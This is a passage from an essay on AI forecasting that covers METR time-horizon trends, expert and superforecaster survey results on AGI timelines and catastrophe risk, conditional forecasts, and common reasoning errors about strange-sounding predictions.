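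Finally, she records the forecast, her reasons, and the growth figures she will use to resolve it. She can't score it for many years, so she also records her 40% probability for 2032, with a precise definition of "taken over". Her log score on that question will be −0.92 if it happens and −0.51 if it doesn't.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) shows how useful such a record can be. Because the *AI 2027* scenario gave specific numbers for 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare them with what happened. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised in July to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other changes.

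### Timelines

Forecasters can use trends and earlier questions whose answers we now know to predict what AI will be able to do, but they have almost no such evidence for predicting extinction or utopia. They should therefore set probabilities for capabilities and outcomes separately, and should not let confidence about a capability make them confident about its consequences.

One widely used trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the longest horizon at 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for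 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. At one doubling every four months, three hours becomes eight in under six months, so these forecasts allow for a sharp slowdown.

However, the trend may be a poor guide to real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at four months per doubling would mean a delay of 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening,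 which would make the delay longer.

LEAP also asked about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters said 80% and 2047. It would be easy to misread this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall distribution:

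| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The question is also about what panellists will say, which may differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after readers noticed that the report had not clearly distinguished the two.

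Superforecasters have become less sceptical since 2022. That year, 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, though under a different definition, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The experts still disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel median is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't show that many panel members would reject it.

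Named researchers who follow AI closely tend to expect much earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought coding automation would require from three years to one. Being impressed is also a kind of gut feeling, and it justifies a change only to the extent that the model was better than he had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, before the large change in November.

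Tadepalli thinks people have read too much into the METR report. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models rather than go back to an older one. He calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, but the OpenAI question seems better because answering it requires weighing AI against something the researchers value.

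Mowshowitz's estimate is in between. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Alexander estimates capability and adoption separately. In 2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that AI would actually be doing half of them less than three years after it became able to. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. Some of his readers offered to bet against a collapse in office employment by the end of 2027, but he could lose that bet even if AI had become able to do the jobs.

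### Outcomes

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The tenth survey, which ended on July 7, asked about benefits under the same scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The median expert's answers were:

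| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |

Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Most groups expected life satisfaction to stay about the same. Many experts thus expect daily life to change much less than AI does. But they also allow for much larger changes, and in the spring survey they gave AI an average 11% chance of mattering as much by 2040 as the rise of humans.

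Conditional forecasts like these are a good defence against the mistake Carlsmith made, because they commit a forecaster in advance to how she will update. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and, for simplicity, treats every other scenario as slow progress. Her overall probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If rapid progress arrives, she should move to 10%. If she moves to 40% instead, either she has learned something else or the 10% didn't reflect what she believed.

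Nobody can yet tell whether such figures are reliable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well they do on conditional and other unusual ones. Smaller events will give some indication sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Even a run of such events would be weak evidence of how often one grows into a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions.

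With so little evidence, people tend to rely on detailed stories. If a scenario has ten details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that *AI 2027* depicts only one of many possible futures. It is a mistake to treat the low probability of the full story as evidence against the broad outcome, which could come about in many other ways. Carlsmith made this mistake. He was so wary of specific predictions that he never pictured talking to an AI, although he had already talked to Siri.

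### Taking strangeness as a sign of truth

Sounding absurd would be evidence for a forecast only if true forecasts sounded absurd more often than false ones. Someone who has watched several ridiculed forecasts come true may start to treat ridicule as a sign that a forecast is right, but many strange futures are possible and at most one of them will happen.

People who expect a catastrophe can also break Carlsmith's rule. In 2018 Carlsmith heard one of them say, roughly, that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If a frightening test result would raise his credence in catastrophe, a reassuring one has to lower it. The rule also means that someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

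A forecaster at 95% already expects to end up at 100% most of the time, and she stays at 95% because she might be wrong. Noticing that she keeps moving in one direction is therefore not enough reason to jump to 100%. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027.
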